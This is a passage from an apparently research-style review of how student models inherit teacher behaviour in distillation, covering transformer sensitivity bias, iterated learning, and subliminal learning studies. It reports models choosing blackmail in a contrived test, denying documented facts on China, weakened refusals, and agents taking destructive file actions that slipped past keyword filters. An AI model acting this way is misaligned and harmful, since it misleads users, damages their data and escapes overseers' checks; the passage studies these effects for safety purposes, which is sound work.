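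For a one-feature rule such as "refuse large requests", the answer changes only when the size does, so the sensitivity is 1 everywhere. Parity is the other extreme. A parity clerk would refuse if an odd number of the four features were "yes". Changing any one feature switches the count between odd and even, so the sensitivity is always 4.

The exception rule's sensitivity is between theirs at some inputs and below theirs at others. A large, non-urgent request has sensitivity 2, because making it either small or urgent would get it approved. Large urgent requests and small non-urgent ones have sensitivity 1, and small urgent ones have sensitivity 0.

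| Clerk's rule | Average sensitivity | Kinds of request with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 16 |
| Plain rule | 1 | 0 |
| Exception rule | 1 | 4 |
| Sheet filled in by tossing coins | 2, on average | 1, on average |
| Parity | 4 | 0 |

Parity is easy to state, but transformers have great difficulty learning it on long inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* At each layer, a transformer takes weighted averages over the positions in its input. If there are $n$ positions, changing one typically moves the average by about $1/n$, which is too little to reverse the output when $n$ is large. Layer normalisation, which divides the network's internal values by their spread, can magnify the change if the spread is very small, but keeping the spread that small takes finely tuned parameters.

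Hahn and Rofin prove that such solutions are fragile. They define sharpness, $S_{\rho,n}$, as the average squared change in the output after a random nudge of size $\rho$ to the parameters. For a transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and outputs of +1 or −1,

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\ \liminf_{n \to \infty}\ S_{\rho,n} \ \ge\ \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\text{as}_n}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

The last term is tiny for a wide network. For parity, $\text{as}_n/n$ is 1 at every length, so even an arbitrarily small change to the solution ruins it if the input is long enough. Training that moves in small steps is therefore unlikely to find that solution. For a one-feature rule, the ratio is $1/n$, so the bound vanishes as $n$ grows.

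The experiments agreed with the theory. As inputs grew from 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily for parity. For three less sensitive functions, including a one-feature rule, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose.

In another experiment, they generated random yes-or-no functions of ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and had them label the rest. The functions the transformers learned were less sensitive than the true ones, and the gap was larger when the transformers had seen fewer examples. So a transformer tends to label inputs missing from its data the way it labels similar inputs.

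Two papers from 2026 support the distinction between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* proves that a one-layer transformer can't compute parity on long inputs, but constructs a four-layer one that can. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues prove in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that a transformer with randomly chosen parameters almost certainly has some inputs of sensitivity 0 once the inputs are long enough. By comparison, a function chosen by tossing a coin for every input has such an input only about 63% of the time. In their experiments, the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training.

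### What sensitivity means for context-sensitive teachers

None of this shows that transformers copy context-insensitive rules better, since the plain rule and the exception rule have the same average sensitivity. Kövér and colleagues' theorem even rules out one-feature rules on sufficiently long inputs, because such rules have no inputs of sensitivity 0, but it doesn't rule out the exception rule, which has sensitivity 0 on a quarter of all inputs. Transformers learn one-feature rules reliably at moderate lengths, so the theorem is a poor guide to an office with four features.

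A preference for low sensitivity can also help a student extend an exception. Suppose its records cover every kind of request except the four that are large and urgent. Refusing all four gives the plain rule and approving all four gives the exception rule. Both rules have an average sensitivity of 1, so the preference doesn't favor either. If one added record shows the clerk approving a large urgent request, approving the other three keeps the average sensitivity at 1, while refusing any of them raises it to at least 1.25. A student with this preference therefore extends the exception correctly from a single example.

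The difficult rules depend on many features together. With parity, a student that knows three of the four features still can't do better than guess. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which compares transformers with feed-forward networks, cites earlier work that identifies this as the main obstacle to learning parity, because there are no simpler correlations to learn first. The exception rule has such correlations, since size alone helps to predict the answer.

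A student language model may also avoid the difficulty by working in steps. To find the parity of a long string, it can write down the parity so far after reading each bit, so that each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin found that with this method, sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits. A student trained on a teacher's written reasoning might therefore learn a sensitive rule that it couldn't learn from the final answers alone.

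Hahn and Rofin list several limits to their results. The theorem concerns very long inputs and a single output, and it applies to encoders, which read the whole input at once, whereas most language models read from left to right. It also describes the solutions available to the network but not how training moves between them. Many teachers are also transformers and probably have the same bias. A human or an ordinary computer program is more likely to follow a rule that is hard for a transformer student to learn.

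### Students that exaggerate their teacher's confidence

The training procedure has its own bias, which affects even a student with the same architecture as its teacher. Stanton and colleagues measured the average mismatch within such pairs. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, examined the mismatch on each input by comparing the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, that the two models gave the teacher's most likely answer.

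In most of more than 20 combinations of networks and datasets, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence or doubt. On images, the student tended to be even less sure than the teacher when the teacher was unsure, while on most of the text tasks it was more confident than the teacher when the teacher was confident. The exceptions included some text tasks in which the student's architecture differed from the teacher's. The pattern also appeared when the two architectures were identical, so the student's lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation.

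Nagarajan and colleagues trace the exaggeration to gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps. It learns strong patterns in the data faster than weak ones. In a simple linear model, training for time $t$ captures a share $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of a pattern of strength $\lambda$. If the teacher trains for time $T$ and the student then trains on its outputs for time $t$, the student captures only

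$$(1-e^{-\lambda t})(1-e^{-\lambda T}).$$

If the teacher and student each train for one unit of time on a strong pattern ($\lambda = 2$) and a weak one ($\lambda = 0.5$), the teacher learns 86% of the strong pattern and 39% of the weak one, while the student learns 75% and 15%. The student therefore relies even more on the strong pattern than the teacher does. In this model the student would catch up if it trained for long enough, so the effect depends on stopping early. The same effect also appeared in small non-linear networks trained on handwritten digits.

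This bias can be useful. When Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately mislabelled part of CIFAR-100, the teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels and the student had even less. The student ended up about 3% more accurate than the teacher, which had the same architecture. But distillation lowered accuracy when the teacher had fitted only half of its training data. Nagarajan and colleagues think a poorly fitted teacher may also explain some of the results that Cho and Hariharan attributed to small students, because distillation on ImageNet hurts even when student and teacher are the same size.

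A rare exception can resemble a wrong label, since both are a few examples that go against a strong pattern. A student that tends to filter out a teacher's accidental mistakes might therefore also copy its deliberate exceptions less faithfully. This is only a conjecture, because these experiments tested wrong labels, not deliberate exceptions.

### Copies of copies

If each student goes on to teach the next, the bias acts again at every step. Griffiths and Kalish analysed such chains to explain why human languages, which every generation learns from the one before, have so much in common. They showed that if learners use Bayesian inference and choose each rule with its posterior probability, the chain converges to the learners' prior.

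Suppose every student gives the plain rule a prior of 0.8 and the exception rule 0.2. Each sees one decision on a large urgent request, the only sort on which the rules differ, and each teacher follows its own rule 90% of the time. After seeing a refusal, a student gives the plain rule a probability of

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.973.$$

After an approval, the figure is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.308. A plain-rule teacher refuses 90% of the time and approves 10%, so the chance that its student switches to the exception rule is

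$$0.9 \times 0.027 + 0.1 \times 0.692 \approx 0.094.$$

For an exception-rule teacher, the chance that the student switches to the plain rule is 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or about 0.374. The chain settles when 80% of students hold the plain rule, because switches in the two directions then balance (0.8 × 0.094 and 0.2 × 0.374 are both about 0.075).

| Generation | Chance of the plain rule if the original teacher used it | If the original teacher used the exception rule |
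|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 37% |
| 2 | 86% | 57% |
| 3 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 77% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |

By the tenth generation, the original teacher's rule has almost no effect on which rules the students use. Individual students still switch between rules, but the proportion of students using each rule no longer changes.

The same thing happens with any set of rules. If the teacher's rule is itself a random draw from the prior, then averaging the student's posterior over all the records it might see gives back the prior:

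$$\sum_D P(h \mid D)\,P(D) = P(h).$$

More evidence per generation slows the chain down but doesn't change its long-run probabilities. With five decisions per generation, the probability of switching falls to about 0.008 from the plain rule to the exception rule and 0.033 in the other direction. A chain that starts with the exception rule then has only a 27% chance of holding the plain rule after ten generations, though that chance eventually rises to 80%. When the records can't distinguish two rules, the first student already chooses between them according to its prior.

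The result holds only if all the students have the same prior, know how often teachers make mistakes and learn only from the previous generation. It must also be possible for later generations to move from one rule to another. This would be impossible if teachers never made mistakes and every record distinguished the rules, because each student would then copy its teacher perfectly.

The outcome also changes if students always choose the most probable rule. In the example, a refusal then always leads to the plain rule and an approval to the exception rule, because the plain rule's probability after an approval, 0.308, is below one half. Only a teacher's mistake can cause a switch, so both switching probabilities are 0.1 and the chain settles at 50% for each rule. The prior matters only if the error rate exceeds 20%, in which case every student chooses the plain rule whatever it sees.

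But these students can also favour the plain rule more than their prior does. Suppose each one sees a decision on a random request, with all sixteen kinds equally common. The rules agree on three requests in four, and the student then chooses the plain rule by default. The chance of switching to the plain rule is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.775, and the chance of switching away from it is 0.025. In the long run, about 97% of students hold the plain rule. Students that sample would still settle at 80%.

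Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can be interpreted as choosing the most probable rule. If so, a chain of networks might exaggerate their shared bias where the records are uninformative. But real networks only approximate either kind of learner, so these percentages don't predict what a chain of language models would do.

### When the bias suits the teacher

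A bias toward the plain rule makes that rule easier to copy and the exception rule harder. After seeing one decision on a large urgent request, a student that samples with the 0.8 prior correctly copies a plain-rule teacher 91% of the time and an exception-rule teacher 63% of the time. A student with no preference for either rule would copy each correctly 82% of the time. To copy correctly at least 95% of the time, the biased student needs two decisions from a plain-rule teacher or five from an exception-rule teacher, while the unbiased student needs four from either.

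*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in real networks. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs on strings with some bits flipped at random, paired with the correct answers for the original strings, and then tested them on clean strings. One task was to say whether most of five particular bits out of 20 or 40 were ones. With modest noise, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did, although many runs failed. Networks can therefore learn parity when it involves only a few features.

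On random rules that used only a few bits, however, the transformers usually failed. They predicted the answers for noisy strings almost as well as possible, but got clean strings wrong. Peters and colleagues explain that the best rule for noisy inputs is often simpler than the true rule, and that the transformers' bias then keeps them on that simpler rule.

The clerk's scanner could cause the same problem by misreading marks. Suppose it gets each mark wrong 25% of the time, independently, and all sixteen kinds of request are equally common. The exception rule, applied to the scanned forms, then predicts 78% of the clerk's answers, while approving everything predicts 75%. A modest preference for simple rules could outweigh that difference. If the scanner gets 30% of marks wrong, a request that looks large and non-urgent really is both only 49% of the time, so approving everything is the best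 prediction for any student, whether or not it prefers simple rules. A student could still learn the plain rule from the same scanner's forms, because a request that looks large really is large 70% of the time.

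## Traits copied from outputs that do not show them

Most of the failures so far occurred because the teacher's outputs revealed too little of its rule. Outputs can also reveal more than a reader would notice. If a teacher that likes owls writes only lists of numbers, a student trained on those lists may come to like owls too. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*, where a student acquires a trait (a general tendency, such as a preference or a habit of refusing) from outputs with no visible connection to it.

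### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's request) saying that it loved owls. They had this teacher continue lists of numbers, discarded every reply that broke a strict format, and trained a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the rest. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was. In the version of the study that *Nature* published in April 2026, students of a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

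The 12% figure is the important comparison because those students also trained on lists of numbers. Such training might change which animal a model names even if the teacher has no preference, and comparing students only with the untrained model would not separate this effect from that of the teacher's preference.

The filter might also have missed some clue to the animal. To check this, the researchers asked language models to classify the lists, showed lists to a model as examples in its prompt, and read many themselves. None of these methods reliably detected the trait. Students also picked up preferences from computer code and misalignment from reasoning about mathematics problems. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers after training on its numbers, even though the filter had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

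Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5. This suggests that the lists did not contain a hidden message about owls, since any capable student should have been able to pick one up. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI probably trained both from the same saved model.

A favourite animal is a very simple, fixed trait, and the researchers acknowledge that more complex traits need separate study. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated outputs can transmit a trait, but it does not show whether they can transmit a conditional rule.

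### One small step from a shared start

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the student needs the same base model. It covers one very small step of gradient descent. Zhang and Chen (2026) set out the theorem's core in a few lines in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that the teacher and the student both start from. The teacher's training gives it the trait and moves its parameters by $\Delta$. Let $z(\theta)$ be the outputs that the student will train on, and let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each parameter. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by

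$$z(\theta_0+\Delta) - z(\theta_0) \approx J\Delta.$$

Suppose the student reduces half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With a step size of $\eta$, its first step is

$$\delta = \eta\,J^\top J\Delta.$$

Multiplying this step by the teacher's own change shows whether the two point the same way:

$$\Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. It points partly along that change unless the teacher's training left these outputs unchanged, to a first approximation. This holds whatever the outputs are about. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on some training loss, then $\Delta$ points down the slope of that loss, and the student's step lowers the same loss.

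A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, illustrates this. The model's liking for owls is $a$, and the number it writes is $a+b$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $a$ to 1, so its number also rises to 1. The student is trained only on this number. Gradient descent raises the student's two parameters equally until they add up to 1, so each ends at one half. The student now writes the same number as the teacher and has acquired half of its liking for owls.

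The guarantee doesn't cover every trait of the teacher. Suppose another trait equals $a - 2b$. The owl training raised it to 1 in the teacher as a side effect, but it falls to −½ in the student, even though the student moved towards the teacher.

The theorem also covers only the first step, whereas real training takes many, during which $J$ changes. Developers usually train with optimisers that rescale the step for each parameter, which can turn it away from $\Delta$, and a filter changes the mix of outputs that the student imitates. If the student and teacher have different starting points, the argument fails even for one step. The student then has its own matrix $J'$, and the product becomes $\eta\,(J'\Delta)\cdot(J\Delta)$, assuming the two models' outputs matched at the outset, which can be negative. For example, a student that writes $b-a$ instead of $a+b$ would lower $a$ to raise its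 number, and would come to dislike owls. Models with different starting points may still pass on traits, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

Zhang and Chen used small image classifiers to test what happens outside the theorem's limits. Cloud and colleagues had already shown that a student could learn to recognise handwritten digits without seeing a digit or the teacher's scores for digits. In Zhang and Chen's version, each network had ten outputs for the digits and six spare ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same random parameters as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's six spare outputs on random noise alone. In most settings, it then classified digits nearly as well as the teacher. It did worse when training had moved the teacher's parameters a long way, as one would expect if the approximation behind the theorem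 no longer held.

In another test, of a much narrower trait, the teacher classified both digits and clothes but had learned to label trousers as sandals and sandals as trousers. The student learned to match only the teacher's scores for digits. A very small ordinary network swapped the two clothing labels 41% as often as its teacher, wider ones swapped them less often, and two convolutional networks hardly ever did. A simulated quantum network swapped them 95% as often as its teacher.

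To explain the difference, Zhang and Chen estimated how much of the change behind the swap a student could reconstruct from the digit scores. The share was about 0.11 for the small network and 0.73 for the quantum one. In the two-parameter example, the corresponding share for owls is one half. The student acquired the swap to the extent that the teacher's answers about digits had also changed when the teacher learned it. The swap resembles a conditional behaviour because it affects only two kinds of picture, but this did not determine whether it transferred.

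### How numbers can carry a preference

The theorem doesn't specify what the student learns from the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier explanations. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens in a model's vocabulary are coupled by chance, so making a certain number more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues then found that students still acquired the trait from training data without the coupled numbers. They traced the signal to a small set of divergence tokens, where teachers with different favourites would have written different tokens.

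Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the text. Blank and colleagues looked for what that signal changes inside the student. They recorded a model's activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) with a prompt such as "You love cats" and with a neutral prompt. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a steering vector. Adding it to the activations of an untreated model pushes it towards liking cats.

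Students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a shift in their own activations in a similar direction. When the researchers kept the cat prompt but removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Students did acquire it when the researchers used the vector instead of the prompt. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed over half of its preference.

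The vectors also helped predict which traits would transfer. Across 16 animals, how often a vector made a model name its animal correlated with how often students of that animal's teacher named it (rank correlation 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on a Qwen model's stated favourite, and its students did not learn those preferences. Students also copied random vectors that corresponded to no trait. They seem to learn the vector itself, and they acquire a trait only if the vector produces one.

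If Blank and colleagues are right, subliminal learning should pass on general leanings more readily than conditional rules such as "recommend cats to adults and dogs to children". A steering vector is the same for every prompt, although its effects vary. A push towards cats, for example, shows only when someone asks about animals. One constant push could hardly produce the conditional rule, which needs different pushes for adults and children, and the average of the two might favour neither animal. This is a prediction, since the traits they tested were general ones, such as favourite animals and talking like a pirate.

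Their explanation is also incomplete. In the Qwen model, adding the student's vector did not reproduce the whole preference. Blank and colleagues found that preferences transferred only when training adjusted a small set of added parameters, and only with optimisers that rescale each parameter's step. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, when they trained all its parameters with plain gradient descent. In their data, a vector's effectiveness no longer predicted transfer once they allowed for the strength of the teacher's preference.

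Tang and colleagues also found that, for some models, the hidden signal is largely which numbers the teacher prefers. They counted how often a biased teacher started its lists with each number. Then they took lists from an untouched model and replaced every number with a random draw in the same proportions, which destroyed any pattern in the order. Students of Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference they got from the real lists. In four OLMo models, the figure was 5% to 36%.

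### Students from another family

The shared starting point helps a great deal but is not necessary. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students on numbers from teachers that differed from the students in controlled ways. They also trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model, then counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control did.

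| What teacher and student have in common | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, different starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither, but same design and data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

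Every row has far more such runs than chance would produce. But the researchers tried many training settings, so the table is better evidence that transfer between different models can happen than of how often it would happen in practice.

Numbers carry very little meaning that two unrelated models could share, but ordinary answers carry more. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harming people for the sake of its task and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered thousands of science and reasoning questions, and students learned only from the correct answers. The test put each student in the role of an agent that could either pursue its objective or avoid a stated risk to people.

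| | Avoided harm, harm-avoiding version | Avoided harm, harm-accepting version |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen3-32B | 56.3% | 24.9% |
| Student, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Student, Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

Two students trained on correct answers to the same science questions made very different choices about human safety. Teachers based on a Mistral model had a weaker and less consistent effect.

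Tang and Yen used these students to test the divergence tokens. At about 2% of the positions in the answers, the other teacher would have written something different, often an ordinary word such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of training narrowed the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not have this effect, so the divergence tokens evidently carried much of the signal, but not all of it.

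These students copied more than a rule about harming people. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher, like the teacher itself, also became more cautious in test scenarios where only property was at risk and such a rule would make no difference. They did not become safer in every respect, since their willingness to answer harmful requests did not change consistently. Tang and Yen describe the students' change as a shift in how they trade safety against getting the job done.

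### Replacing answers and deleting them

If a model can pick up unwanted traits from answers that don't show them, deleting the bad answers may not be enough to keep them out. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied this with Gemini 3 Flash. They took a version that had not yet been trained on example answers and trained copies of it on different models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts, which came from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Because the prompts were the same, any difference between the copies had to come from the answers.

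Two unwanted traits, date confusion (doubting that the year is really 2026) and blackmail in a contrived test scenario, persisted in the student trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not in the one trained on the answers supplied with the Olmo data. A third trait, expressing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, changed little with the choice of teacher.

The team then selected a small group of prompts for each trait. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts on which either model's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 on which either answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on only those prompts removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

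Deleting records can't rule out a rule that fitted them, which explains this otherwise odd result. The student still learns how to treat dates or role-play from the thousands of Gemini answers that remain. A replacement can rule out the unwanted behaviour directly because it is a counterexample.

An independent researcher repeated the experiment in July 2026 with open models and 20,000 prompts. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, nearly always chose blackmail in the test. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, came from a different model family and had already been trained as an assistant.

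| Training data for the student | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| The same, with 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same, with another model's answers to those prompts | 8.7% |

The other model was Qwen3.5-9B, which chose blackmail in only 2% of its own trials, so the replacements removed most but not all of the effect. Blackmail did not transfer when the student was the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B, where the rate stayed between 0% and 1%. The reason isn't clear. Both students understood the scenario well enough to engage with it.

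Google DeepMind thinks these students copied a readiness to play a part, rather than a rule about when to blackmail someone, and blackmailed when the test gave them a dramatic part. Two findings support this: replacing role-play answers was successful, and the Gemini students blackmailed more often than their teachers, which we would not expect if they had copied the teachers' rule. Students showed less date confusion than their teachers, however. The team takes these mismatches, together with the different starting points of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, as evidence against subliminal learning in the strict sense. Mild versions of a trait, too faint for a filter to catch, could have a similar effect.

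A student might also work out which model wrote its training data, and then act the way it has read such models act. The July replication tested this with Gemma 3 27B, a teacher that tends to express distress. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from calling itself Gemma, but the student still expressed just as much distress as before.

### Two results on political censorship

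The same replication measured denials of documented facts on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the detention of Uyghurs. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the facts. The student, a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, denied about 1% before training on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 general prompts and about 35% afterward. A filter had removed every China-related answer from the training data, only four in all, so the student must have learned to deny the facts from answers on other subjects.

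Again, a few targeted answers made a large difference. The student's rate rose to 48% with 660 added questions about China answered by Qwen, and fell to about 5% when an honest model answered the same questions.

In the same month, CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models to businesses, reported that censorship had not passed to its student. According to Semafor, CTGT trained a model for financial reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refuses politically sensitive questions about China or answers them in China's favour. The researchers then asked 152 pairs of questions, each with one about China and a similar one that was not, and had models from four other companies judge the replies. The student said the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", whereas its teacher had said there was no evidence of such camps.

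CTGT published this result itself and has a commercial interest in the question, since its chief executive says fear of inherited censorship makes firms in regulated industries hesitate. The company doesn't use Chinese models in its products. Its study covers one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship didn't carry over.

Both findings may be right. Neither student had much material about China to learn from, so that can't explain the difference. But the Llama student trained on general prompts, which give a teacher many chances to show how it handles opinion, history and authority, whereas the other student trained on calculations of cash flow and option prices, which give few. The Llama student was also a small model with no training as an assistant, so it had to learn from Qwen how to answer questions. A student with established habits might have kept them, but Semafor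 doesn't say which model CTGT started from.

The measures differ too. The replication counted denials of specific facts, while CTGT compared treatment of matched questions. A student that repeats official phrasing without denying anything would do well on the replication's test and perhaps badly on CTGT's. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to train the same student on both kinds of data and give it both tests.

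The teacher, Qwen, is frank on most subjects and evasive on a few, so its censorship is a conditional behaviour. It would be striking if the Llama student had learned this behaviour from data that included almost none of those few subjects. But the student may instead have learned a general deference to official accounts, which would produce the same denials. Asking it about other governments' misdeeds would help to show which it learned.

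### More data makes the copy more specific

Nearly all the demonstrations with numbers use a lot of data, often tens of thousands of lists. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as a noisy inverse problem, in which the student must work backwards from many slightly informative outputs to the one change that produced them. Errors too small to notice in a single step can then dominate the final result.

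Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of more data in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They trained students on lists from teachers with 16 different favourite animals, and counted the cases in which the teacher's animal gained more than every other animal on a fixed list. The count rose from 2 of the 16 with 1,000 examples to 14 with 40,000. For favourite plants, it rose from 2 with 10,000 examples to 11 with 100,000.

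With little data, the students learned roughly what sort of thing the teacher liked, and they learned which one only with more examples. Their early mistakes show this. A teacher that loved tigers could produce a student that preferred lions, and students of plant-loving teachers tended to settle on ferns or roses. This is direct evidence that a student can copy a broad disposition before a specific one.

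Dong and colleagues kept the total at 60,000 rows and varied how many were distinct. Students trained on more distinct examples copied the trait better, so repeating examples was less effective than adding new ones. More data also increased the transfer of harmful behavior. When the teacher had an "evil" system prompt, unsafe answers rose from 10.7% with 10,000 lists to 33.7% with 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A developer who first tested a small sample of the data would have underestimated the problem.

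The form of the outputs changes how much data the student needs, as it did for ordinary rules. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities, a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Much of the signal seems to have come from the probabilities of animal names that never appeared in the text. Removing those names from the loss cut the transfer sharply but did not eliminate it.

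### Weak and strong versions of a trait

A teacher can also have more or less of a trait. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) made two models less likely to refuse by subtracting a refusal steering vector at increasing strengths. Each teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student built from the same model trained on the answers that passed a quality filter. The table shows how often each teacher and student gave an unsafe answer to 100 harmful prompts.

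| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The Qwen student changed steadily with its teacher. The Llama student hardly changed until its teacher was answering almost everything, and then acquired about a quarter of the change. Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training resists small pushes, and argue that the steady rise in Qwen shows the mildly steered data did carry a signal. That doesn't quite follow, because the same nominal strength can push one model harder than the other. The students still clearly differed, since a teacher at 45% left the Llama student at 5%, while a teacher at 59% brought the Qwen student to 25%.

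Refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones is a conditional rule. Steering made the teachers answer nearly every request, so their behaviour became more uniform. The students never saw a harmful request, so they had no examples of which ones their teachers would now answer. The simplest reading is that the students' refusals became weaker in general, but confirming this would require checking whether student and teacher answered the same harmful requests, not just comparing their rates.

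Students of steered teachers picked up the change from harmless text, while students of backdoored teachers hardly ever picked up triggered refusals that way. This may be because steering could affect every answer a teacher gave.

### Agents that delete things

The traits so far are mostly things that models say. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* tested a habit of action in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The researchers trained a teacher on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something, such as a spam account. The teacher then did safe tasks, such as listing files. A filter discarded every record that contained words like "delete", "remove" or "wipe", and the student trained on the rest.

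On new tasks where deleting was possible but archiving or suspending would also work, a Llama student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. This is an average, and results varied widely between training runs, as they did in the rest of the study. When the researchers let agents act over several turns and see the results, 33.9% of the student's attempts permanently destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the model without this training.

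Some of the change came from the training format rather than the teacher's habit. In a control, the teacher learned the same 150 tasks with reversible actions in place of destructive ones, and students still became somewhat more destructive. The format's effect disappeared once agents could investigate before acting, while the effect of the habit remained.

The filter may have added to the signal. It kept between 64 and 245 of the 400 records from each biased teacher, but nearly all of the controls' records. The surviving records are an unusual selection, and a student can learn from that selection even if each record looks harmless. The researchers also point out that auditors can't detect a pattern in the whole set by checking records one at a time.

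The student deleted things in cases that didn't call for it, although its teacher had learned to delete in cases that did. The student seems to have learned a default of deleting more than a rule about what to delete. The effect was also smaller in a more realistic setting, TerminalBench, which consists of real tasks in a command shell. The habit there was setting file permissions to give every user full access. Students did this in 7.7% of the relevant tasks, compared with 0% for the baseline.

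### Ten generations of owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through a chain of students. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it write 30,000 lists of numbers. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the lists that passed a filter, then wrote lists for the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. The researchers ran three such chains.

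The original teachers mentioned owls in every reply to questions about choosing an animal. Their students did so in 55.6% of replies, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untouched model never mentioned them in 300 replies. After the large first drop, the rate fell by about a tenth of its value per generation on average. This decline fits the expectation that chains of learners drift towards their own starting assumptions, but the trait was still clearly present at the end. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their lists passed the filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

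All the training used Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers removed that prompt from the test, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. A developer who tested them only without the prompt would have concluded that the preference was gone.

Vo and colleagues measured how far each student's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction that owl training had moved the teachers in the other two chains. The movement was still positive on every test question, with or without the system prompt. They then averaged the change in a tenth-generation student's activations, measured with the default prompt, and added that average to the original model. With this change, the original model began to mention owls even without the prompt, although the student did not.

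Every training example used the same system prompt, so the students could not learn from the data whether the preference was meant to depend on it. "Prefer owls" and "prefer owls under this prompt" fit the examples equally well. By the tenth generation the students were behaving according to the second rule, which nobody had intended, even if the underlying shift did not depend on the prompt.
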